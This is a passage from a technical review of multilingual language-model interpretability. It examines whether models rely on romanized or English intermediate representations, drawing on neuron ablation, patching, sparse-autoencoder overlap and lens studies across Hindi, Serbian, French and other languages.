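#### Damaging the neurons for Hindi

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, came closer to testing whether the model needs the romanized form. They identified neurons that respond selectively to Hindi and divided them into those that respond only to Devanagari and those that also respond to romanized Hindi. While a model processed Hindi, they replaced the activity of one group with its average for English text.

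They measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less accurately. The table gives perplexity after the intervention divided by perplexity before it, so 1 means no change.

| Model | Devanagari-only neurons | Neurons shared with romanized Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.31 | 1.05 |
| Llama-3 8B | 7.74 | 1.06 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.68 | 2.23 |

In the two Llama models, random sets of neurons gave ratios between 0.95 and 0.99.

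Many of Llama-3.2 1B's continuations switched from Hindi to fluent English, which is easier for the model to predict, so the 0.31 does not mean that the model became better at Hindi. Some switched to other languages such as Bengali, and Verma and colleagues use these switches to explain the rise in Llama-3 8B. The number is hard to interpret without reading the output, because a change of language can move perplexity in either direction.

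If Hindi in its native script depended on a romanized form, damaging the shared neurons might harm it. The harm was slight in the Llama models. In Gemma-2 2B, perplexity more than doubled, although Verma and colleagues describe the effects of shared neurons in this model as smaller. But they selected these neurons by their response to romanized input, and nobody has checked whether the same neurons are active when romanized tokens appear in the lens.

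The switch to English is also weak evidence that the model defaults to English. The replacement activity came from English text, so the intervention added an English signal as well as removing a Hindi one.

Another experiment in the same study produced a more suggestive error. Verma and colleagues zeroed the neurons in Llama-3.2 1B that stay selective for Hindi when the words of a sentence are shuffled. The model then began to mix scripts within words. In one continuation it wrote किरायedarों for किरायेदारों (*kirayedaron*, "tenants"). The prompt contained this word entirely in Devanagari, so the model did not copy the Latin *edar* from it.

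This is a romanized piece of a Hindi word, in the correct position, in the model's output. Damaging random neurons did not cause such mixing. The error suggests that the Latin spelling was available as an alternative and that the model produced it when the native spelling weakened. However, this is only one word, and most of the other published examples involve names or English words, as in लockwood and कriminal. Both accounts also predict this kind of error, since a romanized form could appear because the final conversion failed or because a competing spelling scored higher.

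### The missing experiment

To separate the two accounts, researchers would have to remove the romanized signal while leaving the rest of the hidden state as intact as possible. If the model needs *phool* to write फूल, its spelling should get worse without that signal. As of November 2026, no published study appears to have run this test.

Suppose the model is about to write a native token with vector uₙ, and the lens shows a romanized piece with vector uᵣ. Take the part of uᵣ at right angles to uₙ and scale it to length one. Call the result r, and replace the hidden state h with

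h′ = h − (h · r) r

Since r · uₙ = 0, it follows that h′ · uₙ = h · uₙ. Ignoring normalization, the native token's score at that layer is unchanged, while the romanized piece loses the part of its score that it does not share with the native token. For a word with several spellings, the experimenter would remove the directions for all of them together.

Later layers could rebuild the signal, so the experimenter would have to remove it at every layer and generation step where romanized tokens appear. Running the lens again could confirm that the tokens were gone. The main result would be the share of words the model then spells correctly in native script.

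Several comparisons would help to interpret the result:

| Comparison | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Remove a random direction of similar strength | Measures the harm from any disturbance of that size |
| Remove the romanized pieces of an unrelated word | Checks that the effect is specific to the word |
| Remove the English word "flower" | Compares dependence on English with dependence on romanization |
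| Remove *phool* while the model writes romanized Hindi | Confirms that the removal is strong enough to matter |

The test should use words for which the lens finds romanized pieces, though such words are a minority at any given layer. Saji and colleagues supplied the correct answer at each step, so their counts do not show whether the model would have spelled the other words correctly by itself. Letting the model write freely would show whether it makes more mistakes on words without a visible romanized form, but this correlation would be weaker evidence than an intervention.

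A fall in accuracy wouldn't prove that the model needs the Latin letters, because the direction for *phool* might also carry the word's sound, and the model might need only the sound. Unchanged accuracy would be easier to interpret but not conclusive, because the model might have another way to produce the word. Gandikota and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in their image task. Patching 32 heads that read letters from the picture redirected 74% of answers, yet blocking those heads from the image left 88% of answers correct, because other parts of the model had also read the letter.

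An experimenter could also insert a romanized form instead of removing one. The Hindi words for "flower" and "fruit" are फूल (*phool*) and फल (*phal*). If replacing the signal for *phool* with the one for *phal* made the model write फल, that would show that later layers can turn a romanized signal into native script. Gandikota and colleagues did the equivalent with English by adding the output direction of a new English noun at layer 26 of 36 while the model was answering in German, French or Chinese. In 75% of cases, the model translated the noun into the language of the question. When they added it after the language heads had acted, the model usually wrote the English word.

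The late layers of that model can therefore translate an English signal that a researcher inserts. Both halves of the experiment would be needed to show whether they can do the same with *phal* and whether they rely on such a signal in ordinary writing.

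## Do the native and romanized spellings of a text share one representation?

If a model writes both फूल and *phool* ("flower") from a single internal representation of the word, its hidden states should also be similar when it reads either spelling. The results of three relevant experiments seem to conflict. Saji and colleagues copied a word's hidden states from one prompt into another and got almost the same result whether the word was in native or Latin letters. Karne found that a Serbian sentence activates many of the same sparse autoencoder features in Cyrillic and Latin letters. But Verma and colleagues found that romanizing a text replaces most of the neurons and features associated with its language, and concluded that models process different scripts through "disjoint latent spaces".

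All three experiments concern text the model reads, but latent romanization appears while it writes. A shared representation of the two spellings would be consistent with a romanized intermediate step, but also with such a step being unnecessary.

### Exchanging words between prompts

Saji and colleagues took their patching method from *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024). In the source prompt, for instance, the model has to translate हाथी (*haathi*, "elephant") from Hindi into Italian, and in the target prompt it has to translate the Malayalam word for "sun" into Italian. Both prompts begin with five worked examples.

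1. Run the source prompt and save the hidden states at the last token of the Hindi word, from layer *j* to the top.
2. Run the target prompt, but replace the hidden states at the last token of the Malayalam word with the saved ones, again from layer *j* to the top.
3. Measure the probability that the model answers *elefante* ("elephant") and the probability that it answers *sole* ("sun").
4. Repeat the procedure with the Hindi in Latin letters, and compare the results.

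The replacement covers all the later layers because the model reads the word over several layers. In Llama-2 7B, Dumas and colleagues found that information about the concept reaches the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, over roughly layers 16 to 20. The replacement worked if it started at layer 15 or earlier. If it started later, the model had already read the original word and translated that instead.

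Saji and colleagues used 200 samples and the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 9B. They plotted the average probability of the source word in Italian against the starting layer *j*, once for native Hindi and once for romanized Hindi. To compare the two curves they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution Q departs from a distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

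The divergence between the native and romanized curves was below 0.01, where 0 means that the distributions are identical. However, a curve with one probability per layer is not a distribution, since its values need not sum to one, and Saji and colleagues do not explain how they converted it. If they treated each layer as a choice between the source word and anything else, a divergence of 0.01 corresponds to probabilities of about 0.80 and 0.74, which is a small difference. If they rescaled each curve to sum to one, the divergence compares only the shapes, so a romanized curve at half the height of the native one would score 0.

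The shapes of the curves are also less informative than their heights. Each curve falls at the layers where the model finishes reading the word in the target prompt, and that prompt is in Malayalam in both conditions. The height of a curve before it falls indicates how well the copied states convey "elephant". The evidence that the heights are similar is the plotted curves, which Saji and colleagues describe as remarkably similar.

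#### Averaging over several languages

A single source language could leave traces of its own in the copied states, so Saji and colleagues also averaged the states over several Indian languages. The reasoning again comes from Dumas and colleagues. Suppose a word's hidden state is the sum of a part *c* for the concept and a part ℓᵢ for language *i*. The average over *k* languages is then

c + (1/k) Σᵢ ℓᵢ

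and the concept survives intact. If concept and language were inseparable, the average would be a mixture that the model could not easily use. Dumas and colleagues averaged over German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian source words and patched the result into a French-to-Chinese prompt. The probability of the correct Chinese word rose. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages did not raise it, so the gain did not come simply from smoothing out differences between prompts.

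Saji and colleagues compared an average over native-script words with an average over romanized ones, and the curves were again nearly identical. They did not average the native and romanized states of the same word together, which would be the closest equivalent of the earlier test. If the two spellings share one concept part, that combined average should work as well as either spelling alone.

#### What interchangeable states imply

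Patching gives causal evidence that the states for हाथी and *haathi* are interchangeable for translating the word into Italian. The states could still differ in many ways that don't affect this task, including which script they encode.

Patching also does not locate the layer at which the two spellings become similar. Even when the replacement starts at the bottom layer, it includes every layer above, so it can succeed if the states become equivalent only by the layer where the model reads them. Saji and colleagues conclude that the model understands romanized input about as well as native input, which is reasonable for the simple, common words they test. The result does not directly support their proposal that romanization is a bridge to native output, because the model always answers in Latin script in this test.

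### Counting shared features

Karne compared the hidden states directly. For each sentence, a sparse autoencoder gives a set of active features, and the Jaccard overlap of two sets A and B is the number of features in both divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap ranges from 0 to 1 and is lower than the share of its features that each sentence has in common with the other. If two sentences each activate 100 features and 50 of these are the same, they activate 150 distinct features in total, so the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. For sets of equal size, an overlap of 0.58 means that each sentence shares about 73% of its features with the other.

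The experiment used 30 sentence triplets, each with an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Karne translated them from English into Cyrillic Serbian with Google Translate and converted the result into Latin letters. Averaged over five Gemma-3 models, the overlap between the two scripts was 0.58 for the same sentence, 0.47 for a sentence and its paraphrase, and 0.28 for unrelated sentences. Model size made a large difference, as shown in the table, where the columns give the number of parameters.

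| Serbian sentences compared | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, different scripts | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrase, both in Latin letters | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Paraphrase, different scripts | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Unrelated, both in Latin letters | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated, different scripts | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

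The rise from 0.50 to 0.65 understates the change, because the overlap between unrelated sentences also fell. The gap between the two overlaps grew from 0.08 in the smallest model to 0.44 in the largest. Most of the overlap in the smallest model therefore has little to do with the meaning of the sentence.

Karne's abstract states that changing a text's script alters the features less than paraphrasing it does. This holds for the three larger models, but in the 1B model the two changes have about the same effect, and in the 270M model paraphrasing alters the features less.

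In the 27B model, unrelated sentences overlap by 0.21 whether or not they are in the same script. If many of the active features indicated Cyrillic or Latin, two Cyrillic sentences would share those features and overlap more than a Cyrillic sentence and a Latin one. Few of the features Karne counted in this model therefore seem to indicate script.

#### The last token

Karne took the features only from the last token of each sentence. The paper does not specify whether that token is a full stop, but it may well be, since the sentences are natural ones of 7 to 13 words. If so, the Cyrillic and Latin versions end in the same token, even though Karne describes the two scripts as having no tokens in common.

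A shared full stop could raise the overlap, since the model might activate the same features at the end of any sentence. It would also raise the overlap for unrelated sentences, so it cannot by itself explain the gap between 0.58 and 0.28. It is a bigger problem for the comparison with paraphrases, because it gives the two scripts the same token at the only position that counts. Without it, they would end in different tokens, as књига and *knjiga* ("book") do. Repeating the measurement without punctuation would show whether the full stop affects the result.

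#### A larger Serbian study

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) reports a follow-up with 300 sentences, using professional translations and paraphrases checked by native speakers. Averaged over all 62 layers of Gemma-3 27B, the feature overlap was 0.73 between the Latin and Cyrillic spellings of the same Serbian sentence, 0.63 between an English sentence and its paraphrase, and 0.50 between Serbian and Russian versions of a sentence, both in Cyrillic. Changing the language therefore altered the features more than changing the script did.

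These numbers also come from the last token. When Karne averaged over all tokens, the comparisons kept the same order but were less distinct from their baselines. The overlap between the scripts also dropped sharply near the output, which is consistent with Gurgurov and colleagues' finding that scripts separate late in Hindi and Arabic.

Even shared features can respond less reliably to one of the scripts. Karne selected features that were active for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose automatically generated labels described a meaning. On the Serbian version of the sentence, these features failed to activate up to 1.35 times as often in Cyrillic as in Latin letters. Jaccard overlap is symmetric, so it cannot reveal this imbalance or show that Latin is the underlying form and Cyrillic the derived one.

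Karne links the weaker response to less training text. Latin-script Serbian has an extra advantage because a model can learn much of it from Croatian text. Croatian is written in Latin script, and *A Survey of Resources and Methods for Natural Language Processing of Serbian* (Marovac, Avdić and Milošević, 2023) describes the differences between Serbian, Croatian, Bosnian and Montenegrin as small.

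### Units that mark a language

Karne counted every active feature. Verma and colleagues counted only those neurons and features, which they call units, that respond much more to some languages than to others. They found them with a measure from *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024), which works as follows for a neuron. For each language, find the share of tokens at which the neuron's activation is above zero. Rescale these shares so that they sum to one, and call them pᵢ. Then compute the entropy

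H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

which is low when the activity is concentrated in a few languages. Suppose one neuron is active at 60% of Hindi tokens but only 2% of English and Russian tokens. Its rescaled shares are 0.94, 0.03 and 0.03, and its entropy is 0.28. A second neuron that is active at 60% of tokens in all three languages has an entropy of 1.10, the highest possible value for three languages. The method selects the first neuron and discards the second.

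*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to them if its entropy is low enough. A unit that responds to Hindi and Marathi could therefore qualify, but one that responds equally to all the languages could not.

Verma and colleagues also required the units to be active often. They excluded neurons below a minimum activation rate, then kept the 1% with the lowest entropy. A sparse feature had to be active in at least 98% of the examples in some language and on at least 10% of that language's tokens. A feature for doors would be excluded, because few sentences mention doors. The features that pass are more likely to respond to what appears in nearly every sentence, such as the script, frequent word endings and common grammatical words.

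*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applied the same entropy measure to programming languages and notes that the measure depends heavily on its thresholds. A neuron in Llama-3.1 8B had to be active at more than 55% of a language's tokens to qualify.

#### Native and romanized units

Verma and colleagues used parallel sentences in 11 languages. They ran the selection separately on the native text and on two romanized versions, one with diacritics and one without, then measured the Jaccard overlap between the selected units.

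The overlap between native and romanized units was typically below 0.3, and was about 0.11 in Llama-3.2 1B and 0.25 in Llama-3 8B. If the two sets are the same size, they share about 20% of their units in the smaller model and 40% in the larger one. "Disjoint" is a fair approximation for the smaller model but too strong for the larger one. The overlap more than doubled between the two models, which agrees with the trend that Karne found in Gemma, although Verma and colleagues emphasize that the separation persists in larger models.

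For comparison, shuffling the words of each sentence while keeping the script gave an overlap of about 0.60. The selection is therefore fairly stable when the words and letters stay the same, so noise in the method alone does not explain the low values for romanized text.

They may still overstate the change inside the model, because a unit's entropy depends on every language in the run. Imagine a neuron that is active on 60% of Hindi tokens in either script. In the native run it responds to little else, so the method selects it. In the romanized run, Urdu and Marathi words in Latin letters might also activate it, which would raise its entropy enough to exclude it. The neuron would then count as lost even though its response to Hindi had not changed. Selecting the units on native text and then measuring how those same units respond to romanized text would avoid this problem.

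The selection also affects the comparison with English. Overlap with English was near zero for every language, even Spanish, which is related to English and uses Latin letters. A method that selects units specific to one or a few languages will find little overlap between most pairs, so the near-zero overlap for romanized Hindi is only weak evidence against English anchoring.

The study does answer well the narrower question of whether a model has a strong signal for "this is Hindi" that does not depend on spelling. If it did, the same units should tend to appear in both lists. Mostly they do not, so the units that best identify Hindi seem to identify it in a particular script.

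### Why the overlaps differ

The high and low overlaps can both come from the same model. Suppose a sentence activates 100 features in each script. Of these, 60 respond to meaning and grammar in many languages, 10 respond to the sentence's language in either script, and 30 respond to only one script. The first 70 are the same for both versions. Counting different subsets gives very different results:

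| Features counted | Shared by both versions | Active in at least one | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All active features | 70 | 130 | 0.54 |
| Only features specific to the language or script | 10 | 70 | 0.14 |

The numbers are invented, but the results are close to the 0.58 that Karne found and the 0.11 that Verma and colleagues found in their smallest model. The patching results are also consistent with this, because translating हाथी into Italian requires the features for "elephant", which the entropy measure would probably discard.

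This would also explain a translation result from Verma and colleagues. They had the models translate native and romanized text into English and scored the output by its similarity to a reference translation. With Russian, Llama-3 8B scored 0.75 from Cyrillic and 0.67 from Latin letters, although the two scripts shared few language-associated units. They conclude that the model understands both scripts but represents them separately. The understanding could instead depend on shared units that were not selected as language-associated.

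Their own analysis of the units that do overlap supports the same conclusion. They tested how well each unit's average activity predicts properties of a language, such as its family, grammar and sound system. Units that appeared in both the native and romanized lists predicted these properties better than units that appeared in only one. The tests covered few languages, so the scores are rough, but the pattern held in both Llama-3.2 1B and Gemma-2 2B.

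#### Typed and software-made romanization

The studies also romanized text differently. Saji and colleagues romanized words with IndicXlit, whose spellings resemble what speakers type. Verma and colleagues used the ICU Transliterator, a general software library that follows a fixed scheme. It converts फूल to *phūla*, with a final vowel that Hindi speakers do not pronounce. Removing the diacritic gives *phula*, but a Hindi speaker would more likely type *phool*. A model's training data may therefore contain many instances of *phool* and very few of *phūla*.

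Even the two software-made versions shared few language-associated units with each other. Both have the same script and language, so part of the low overlap must come from unfamiliar spellings or from the different tokens those spellings produce.

Small models also translated romanized Hindi poorly. Llama-3.2 1B scored 0.58 when translating Hindi from Devanagari but 0.14 from the romanized version. For Llama-3 8B, the scores were 0.72 and 0.42. A model that cannot interpret a romanized text is unlikely to represent it like the original. Russian is therefore a better test, and Verma and colleagues report that the separation persists in Russian.

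Karne makes a related objection to the romanization experiment, that romanized text is largely synthetic and models rarely encounter it. That is fair for *phūla*, but less so for the romanized Hindi that people type, which made up most of the Hindi in Khullar and colleagues' WhatsApp sample.

Serbian does not have this problem because both of its scripts are in ordinary use and have consistent spelling. It therefore isolates the effect of script better than other languages do, but it is also an unusually favourable case, because a model has many chances to link the two spellings of a word. An overlap of 0.73 in Serbian therefore does not predict the overlap in a language whose romanized forms are rare or inconsistent.

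#### Exchanging the designs

Differences in language, spelling and model make it hard to say how much of the conflict comes from the selection of units alone. Model size is probably not the main reason, since Karne's 1B model had an overlap of 0.54 and Verma and colleagues' 1B model had an overlap of about 0.11. But Karne used a Gemma model and Verma and colleagues used a Llama model, and the two studies also used different autoencoders.

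The most direct check would be to apply each method to the text used with the other. Researchers could run the entropy selection on Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin letters, and count all active features for Hindi sentences in Devanagari and in the romanized spelling people type. If selection is the main cause, the language-specific units should overlap little even in Serbian, and the full sets of features should overlap strongly even in Hindi. If the naturalness of the text matters more, Serbian should have the higher overlap under both methods.

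## Is the intermediate signal English or only Latin script?

The Serbian results suggest that script and language can vary separately inside a model. Much of the evidence that models "think in English" comes from models writing Chinese or another language with a non-Latin script, so it does not separate language from script. French and German provide a better test because they share a script with English but usually spell the equivalent word differently.

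### What each hypothesis predicts

English anchoring is the claim that a model's intermediate representations are closer to English than to other languages. A Latin default is the claim that a model tends towards Latin letters, in any language, unless something directs it to another script. A third possibility is that the middle layers represent concepts independently of any language, although these concepts may still be closer to English tokens than to those of other languages.

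| The model writes | English anchoring | Latin default | Language-neutral concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *livre*, French for "book" | "book" before *livre* | *livre* as early as "book" | No fixed order, but "book" may come first if the concept lies nearer to English tokens |
| किताब (*kitab*), Hindi for "book" | "book" before किताब | A Latin spelling in any language, such as *kitab* or "book", before किताब | The same as for French |
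| *le*, French for "the" | "the" before *le* | *le* directly | No clear prediction, because the word carries little meaning |

A model can have both English anchoring and a Latin default. Gurgurov and colleagues propose their substrate for "surface-language representations", which concern spelling more than meaning. A model could therefore have an English-leaning state in its middle layers and a Latin spelling of the target word near the output, as in the Arabic example where "door" came before *ab*.

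English anchoring and language-neutral concepts are harder to tell apart, because "book" can rank first under both hypotheses. Tests with French and German can show whether Latin script alone explains the English readings, but not whether a state is English or only happens to lie nearest to an English token.

### English before French and German

The claim about English comes largely from Wendler and colleagues, who studied Llama-2. Its training text was 89.7% English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese. Their translation, repetition and cloze prompts contained no English. Even the language labels in the French-to-Chinese prompts were in French and Chinese.

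When Llama-2 70B translated into Chinese, no language stood out in layers 1 to 40. The English version of the correct word then led from layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word led in the last ten layers.

The same order appeared when the model wrote French or German. English appeared first and the target language replaced it near the output, in all three tasks and with only minor differences between model sizes. A default to Latin script cannot explain this, because *livre* is already in Latin letters and script alone would not favor "book" over it.

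Wendler and colleagues removed words that begin with the same token in both languages, such as the French *photographier* and the English "photograph", so their result doesn't come from counting a shared beginning as English. The result applies only to words that begin differently in the two languages, and just 56 French words remained in the repetition and cloze tasks.

Tokenization could also contribute, because every English word in the list is a single token but nearly half of these French words are not. Plotting the single-token French words separately would control for both script and token count.

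#### Concepts that lean towards English

Wendler and colleagues propose that Llama-2's middle layers hold concepts, which lie closest to English tokens because the model saw so much English in training. In their account, the last layers then convert a concept into a word of the target language, and English is a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense". They do not conclude that the model translates into English and then works from the translation.

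Their argument rests partly on the low token energy of the middle-layer states, which means the states could hold information other than English words. They also drew a two-dimensional map of states and tokens, in which the paths to Chinese words passed through a cluster of English tokens. The map adds little independent evidence, because they calculated its distances from the same logit-lens probabilities.

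The concept reading and English anchoring fit the French and German results equally well. To choose between them, researchers need evidence about how the model uses the intermediate state.

### Which words appear in English?

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) studied whole sentences rather than single words. Four models each wrote 720 sentences in response to open-ended prompts, and the researchers checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared among the tokens that the logit lens decoded. The table gives the share of words whose English equivalent appeared, for two of the models.

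| Language written | Mixtral-8x22B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 69% | 51% |
| French | 63% | 57% |
| German | 71% | 58% |
| Mandarin | 69% | 55% |

In both models, the frequency of English readings for Mandarin falls within the range for French, German and Dutch. If these readings came only from a preference for Latin letters, they should be common when a model writes Mandarin and rare when it writes the other three languages, which already use Latin letters.

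Words with the same spelling in two languages complicate the comparison. "Water" is both English and Dutch, so finding it in a hidden layer doesn't show which language it belongs to. Such words can raise the rates of English readings for Latin-script languages but not for Mandarin. Schut and colleagues mark the share of English readings that these words could explain, and many remain when that share is excluded.

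A more important gap for the script question is that the researchers looked only for English equivalents, so their counts do not show how often a German word appears while a model writes French. If German words appeared as often as English ones, the pattern would point to Latin script or to shared concepts. This is unlikely because English led strongly in the earlier Llama-2 experiments, but counting words from other languages would settle the question.

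#### Nouns and grammatical words

The English readings were much more common for nouns and verbs than for grammatical words. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*, but no English word appeared before *du* or *le*. Prepositions, articles and conjunctions seldom had an English reading in that model or in Aya-23-35B, a model built for 23 languages.

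This counts against the strongest version of English anchoring, in which a model composes an English sentence and translates it. Such a sentence would need its own articles and prepositions. The pattern is easier to explain if the model represents the meaning of "lake" in a form close to English and takes the grammar from the surrounding French text.

#### Steering with English

Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards topics such as love or animals. They built the steering vectors from text in each language, added them while a model wrote in a given language, and counted a success when the target word appeared in a coherent sentence. Vectors from English text generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in.

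They argue that a universal concept space should respond equally well to vectors from every language. A default to Latin script would not explain why an English vector works better than a French one when the output is French, so this is further evidence that English matters apart from its script.

It is weaker evidence against language-neutral concepts. A model that works best in English may produce a cleaner vector for a topic from English text, even if the vector is not specific to any language. Two of their other results fit this possibility. Vectors for the same topic were fairly similar across languages, particularly in the early middle layers. And when the researchers blended the hidden states from the same capital-city question in two languages, the model usually still gave the correct city, and only the language of the answer changed. The blended states produced answers in English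 more often than in other languages, which suggests a separate preference for English as an output language.

### When does a model settle on a language?

If the English signal is just a property of concepts, it should appear at the same time as the word's content. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer tested which appears first, mainly on Gemma-3 4B, which has 34 layers. They looked for sentences that the model translates well in one direction and badly in another. For example, it might translate a sentence well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese.

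They then copied one hidden state from the successful run into the failing one, at a single layer and only while the model chose its first token. The state came from the last token of the prompt, which follows the name of the target language. They compared four versions of the patch:

- the state from the same sentence
- the state from a different sentence
- the average state over all successful runs
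- the average difference between successful and failing runs, added as a steering vector

If a different sentence works as well as the same one, the patch must be transferring something other than the sentence's content.

#### Language first, content one layer later

In six comparisons, the successful run was a translation into English. The patch had almost no effect before layer 15. At layer 16 it usually switched the output to English, whether the state came from the same sentence or a different one. The chrF++ score measures how much the output's letters and words overlap with an English reference, on a scale of 0 to 100. At layer 15, a state from the same sentence raised the score by 8.0 points and one from a different sentence raised it by 7.8. At layer 16, both raised it by 28.5.

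Content began to matter at layer 17. When both runs had the same target language, copying in the correct sentence's state raised the score by 1.8 points, while copying in another sentence's state lowered it by 2.4. The effect was clearer on a reading test with four answer options. Copying a state from a run on the same question in a language the model handled well gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. States from other questions left accuracy near the 25% expected by chance.

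Most other target languages took effect only at layers 22 to 24. The order was the same in two more models.

| | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| English takes effect | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content takes effect | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Specific target language takes effect | 24 | 28 | 24 |

In Llama-3.1, the switch to English built up over layers 10 to 13. The correct sentence already had a small advantage at layer 13, so the first two stages overlap somewhat. The bottom row comes from the hardest cases, where the model had to choose between closely related languages such as Ukrainian and Russian.

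In Gemma, the signal for English works before any content does, which is hard to explain if English appears only because concepts lie near English tokens. An average over hundreds of sentences also carries this signal as well as a single sentence does. English therefore seems to be partly a separate setting for the output language. However, the experiment covers only the last position in the prompt, so the content may exist earlier at other positions and reach the last one a layer after the language does.

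#### Is it a default?

Qian and Scherrer call the early signal an English default, but the patching results on their own show only that an instruction to write English takes effect early. The states that switched the output to English came from runs whose prompts asked for English. A default would also have to appear when the prompt asks for another language.

A patch from an English run switched 68–94% of outputs, whereas Chinese replaced Khmer in only 44% of cases and Swedish replaced Norwegian in 12%. This difference is suggestive, but some of it may come from the experiment's design, since the patch affects only the first token and many Norwegian and Swedish sentences begin with the same word.

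The logit lens gives more direct evidence because the researchers also applied it to prompts that asked for Nynorsk, one of the two written standards of Norwegian. The probability on Latin-script tokens rose from about 0.50 at layer 15 to 0.81 at layer 17 and 0.94 at layer 19. This rise is consistent with both English anchoring and a Latin default, but it would also occur if the model simply began to write Norwegian, which uses Latin script.

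The grammatical words are more informative. English function words, such as articles and prepositions, made up 0.012 of the probability at layer 16, 0.47 at layer 22 and 0.03 by layer 33. A model biased only toward Latin letters could have gone straight to Norwegian words such as *og* ("and"), without this temporary rise in English function words. The rest of the Latin share may include English nouns, Norwegian words and fragments that belong to no particular language.

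These prompts had English source sentences, so some of the function words could have come from those sentences. Repeating the measurement on the study's Chinese-to-Norwegian prompts would rule that out.

This result also seems to conflict with the finding that grammatical words rarely have an English stage, but the studies looked at different points in the text. Qian and Scherrer looked at the start of a translation, before the model had written any Norwegian, whereas Schut and colleagues looked at words throughout a sentence. After a few words of French, the model may be able to produce the next article, such as "le", without an English stage. The models also differ. Schut and colleagues found the most English in a Gemma model and reported the lack of English grammatical words specifically for Llama and Aya.

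#### Where script still matters

When the target was Russian, Cyrillic tokens stayed rare until layer 24, and Chinese characters also rose only at that layer. Script may explain the delay, since Russian and Chinese are both widely used online and a shortage of training text is not an obvious reason for it.

Qian and Scherrer describe the early stage as a default to English and "high-resource Latin" languages, because targets of this kind formed a single cluster in their results. But the cluster is mostly English. In the successful runs, the only other high-resource Latin-script target that did not compete with a close relative was German, in one comparison where it replaced Chinese. German took effect early, as expected if the default is to Latin script. This is limited evidence, because it comes from one comparison and a state from a German run may have carried the instruction to write German.

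The layer at which a new language takes effect also depends on the language it replaces. Russian and Ukrainian took effect at about layer 17 when they replaced Kashmiri, which Gemma writes poorly. Information about a Cyrillic target is therefore present well before layer 24, but it may not be strong enough to displace a language the model writes better.

The same experiment could separate script from English more fully by replacing Chinese as the target with French, Spanish, Vietnamese and Swahili in turn. If all four took effect as early as English, script would be the better explanation. If only French and Spanish did, the amount of training text would matter more than script. If English took effect earlier than all four, that would favour English anchoring.

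#### A signal without its own features

The early English signal is also hard to reduce to a small set of sparse autoencoder features. Qian and Scherrer tried to reconstruct its direction from the 50 most relevant features, which accounted for 80% of it at layer 13 but only about half at layers 15 and 16, where the direction switches the output language. Adding features associated with English, removing those of the other language, or doing both left the share of English outputs at 0–5%, compared with 76–97% after copying the full state or adding the average difference.

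Counts of language-specific features could therefore miss this signal. Verma and colleagues found near-zero overlap with English, which does not rule the signal out, although they studied other models and selected their features differently.

### One hidden state, two readings

All the lens results depend on converting a hidden state into tokens, and the conversion itself can favour a language. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed this with Jacobian lenses in *Sparse Readout Prism*. A Jacobian lens uses sample texts to estimate how small changes in a middle layer alter the final hidden state, then applies that estimate to convert the middle-layer state before the output step.

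He and colleagues fitted one lens on English texts and another on Chinese texts, then applied both to the same states. For a Chinese prompt about the capital of the United Kingdom, the English lens gave "London" at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B and the Chinese lens gave 伦敦 (London). Across 80 prompts, the two lenses gave different top tokens in 51–80% of cases, depending on the layer. In Ministral-3-8B, they differed in 64–100% of cases, compared with 1–10% for two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language.

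The effect also occurs between languages that share a script. Lenses fitted on English and German disagreed in up to 87% of cases, even when words that are similar in the two languages were excluded. A lens can therefore make a state look like English instead of German, as well as like Latin script instead of Chinese.

The ordinary logit lens isn't fitted to any texts, so this result doesn't overturn the findings about Llama-2. But it shows that a state can support both an English reading and another one. He and colleagues also split each token's score into contributions from features that many tokens share. When the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens, the same feature made the largest contribution to both in 44% of cases in Qwen and about 60% in Ministral. "London" and 伦敦 were one such case. One would expect this if the state encoded the city and each lens supplied the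 language.

Gurnee and colleagues used a Jacobian lens to obtain English tokens from a Chinese prompt, and took the tokens as evidence that the model was computing in English. That inference now needs to be checked with lenses fitted on other languages.

### Models trained on other languages

If English appears because it dominates the training text, it should be weaker in models trained on a more multilingual mix. Bayazit and colleagues compared three models of similar size on translation between languages other than English. In Llama-2 7B, English words kept a fairly high probability through many layers. Their probability was lower in Aya-23 8B and lowest in Apertus 8B, the most multilingual of the three, where the probability of target-language words also rose in earlier layers.

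Their method that compares hidden states directly, without converting them into tokens, gave a different result for Apertus. It often matched a state to a language other than the prompt's, but almost never to English. Instruction tuning, which often uses more English than the original training, made little difference in any of the models. The original training had a larger effect. In OLMo-2, a model trained mainly on English, confident readings of a language other than the prompt's slowly became more common in the decoded text as training went on, but stayed rare in the direct comparison.

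#### Aya-23 and Chinese-LLaMA-2

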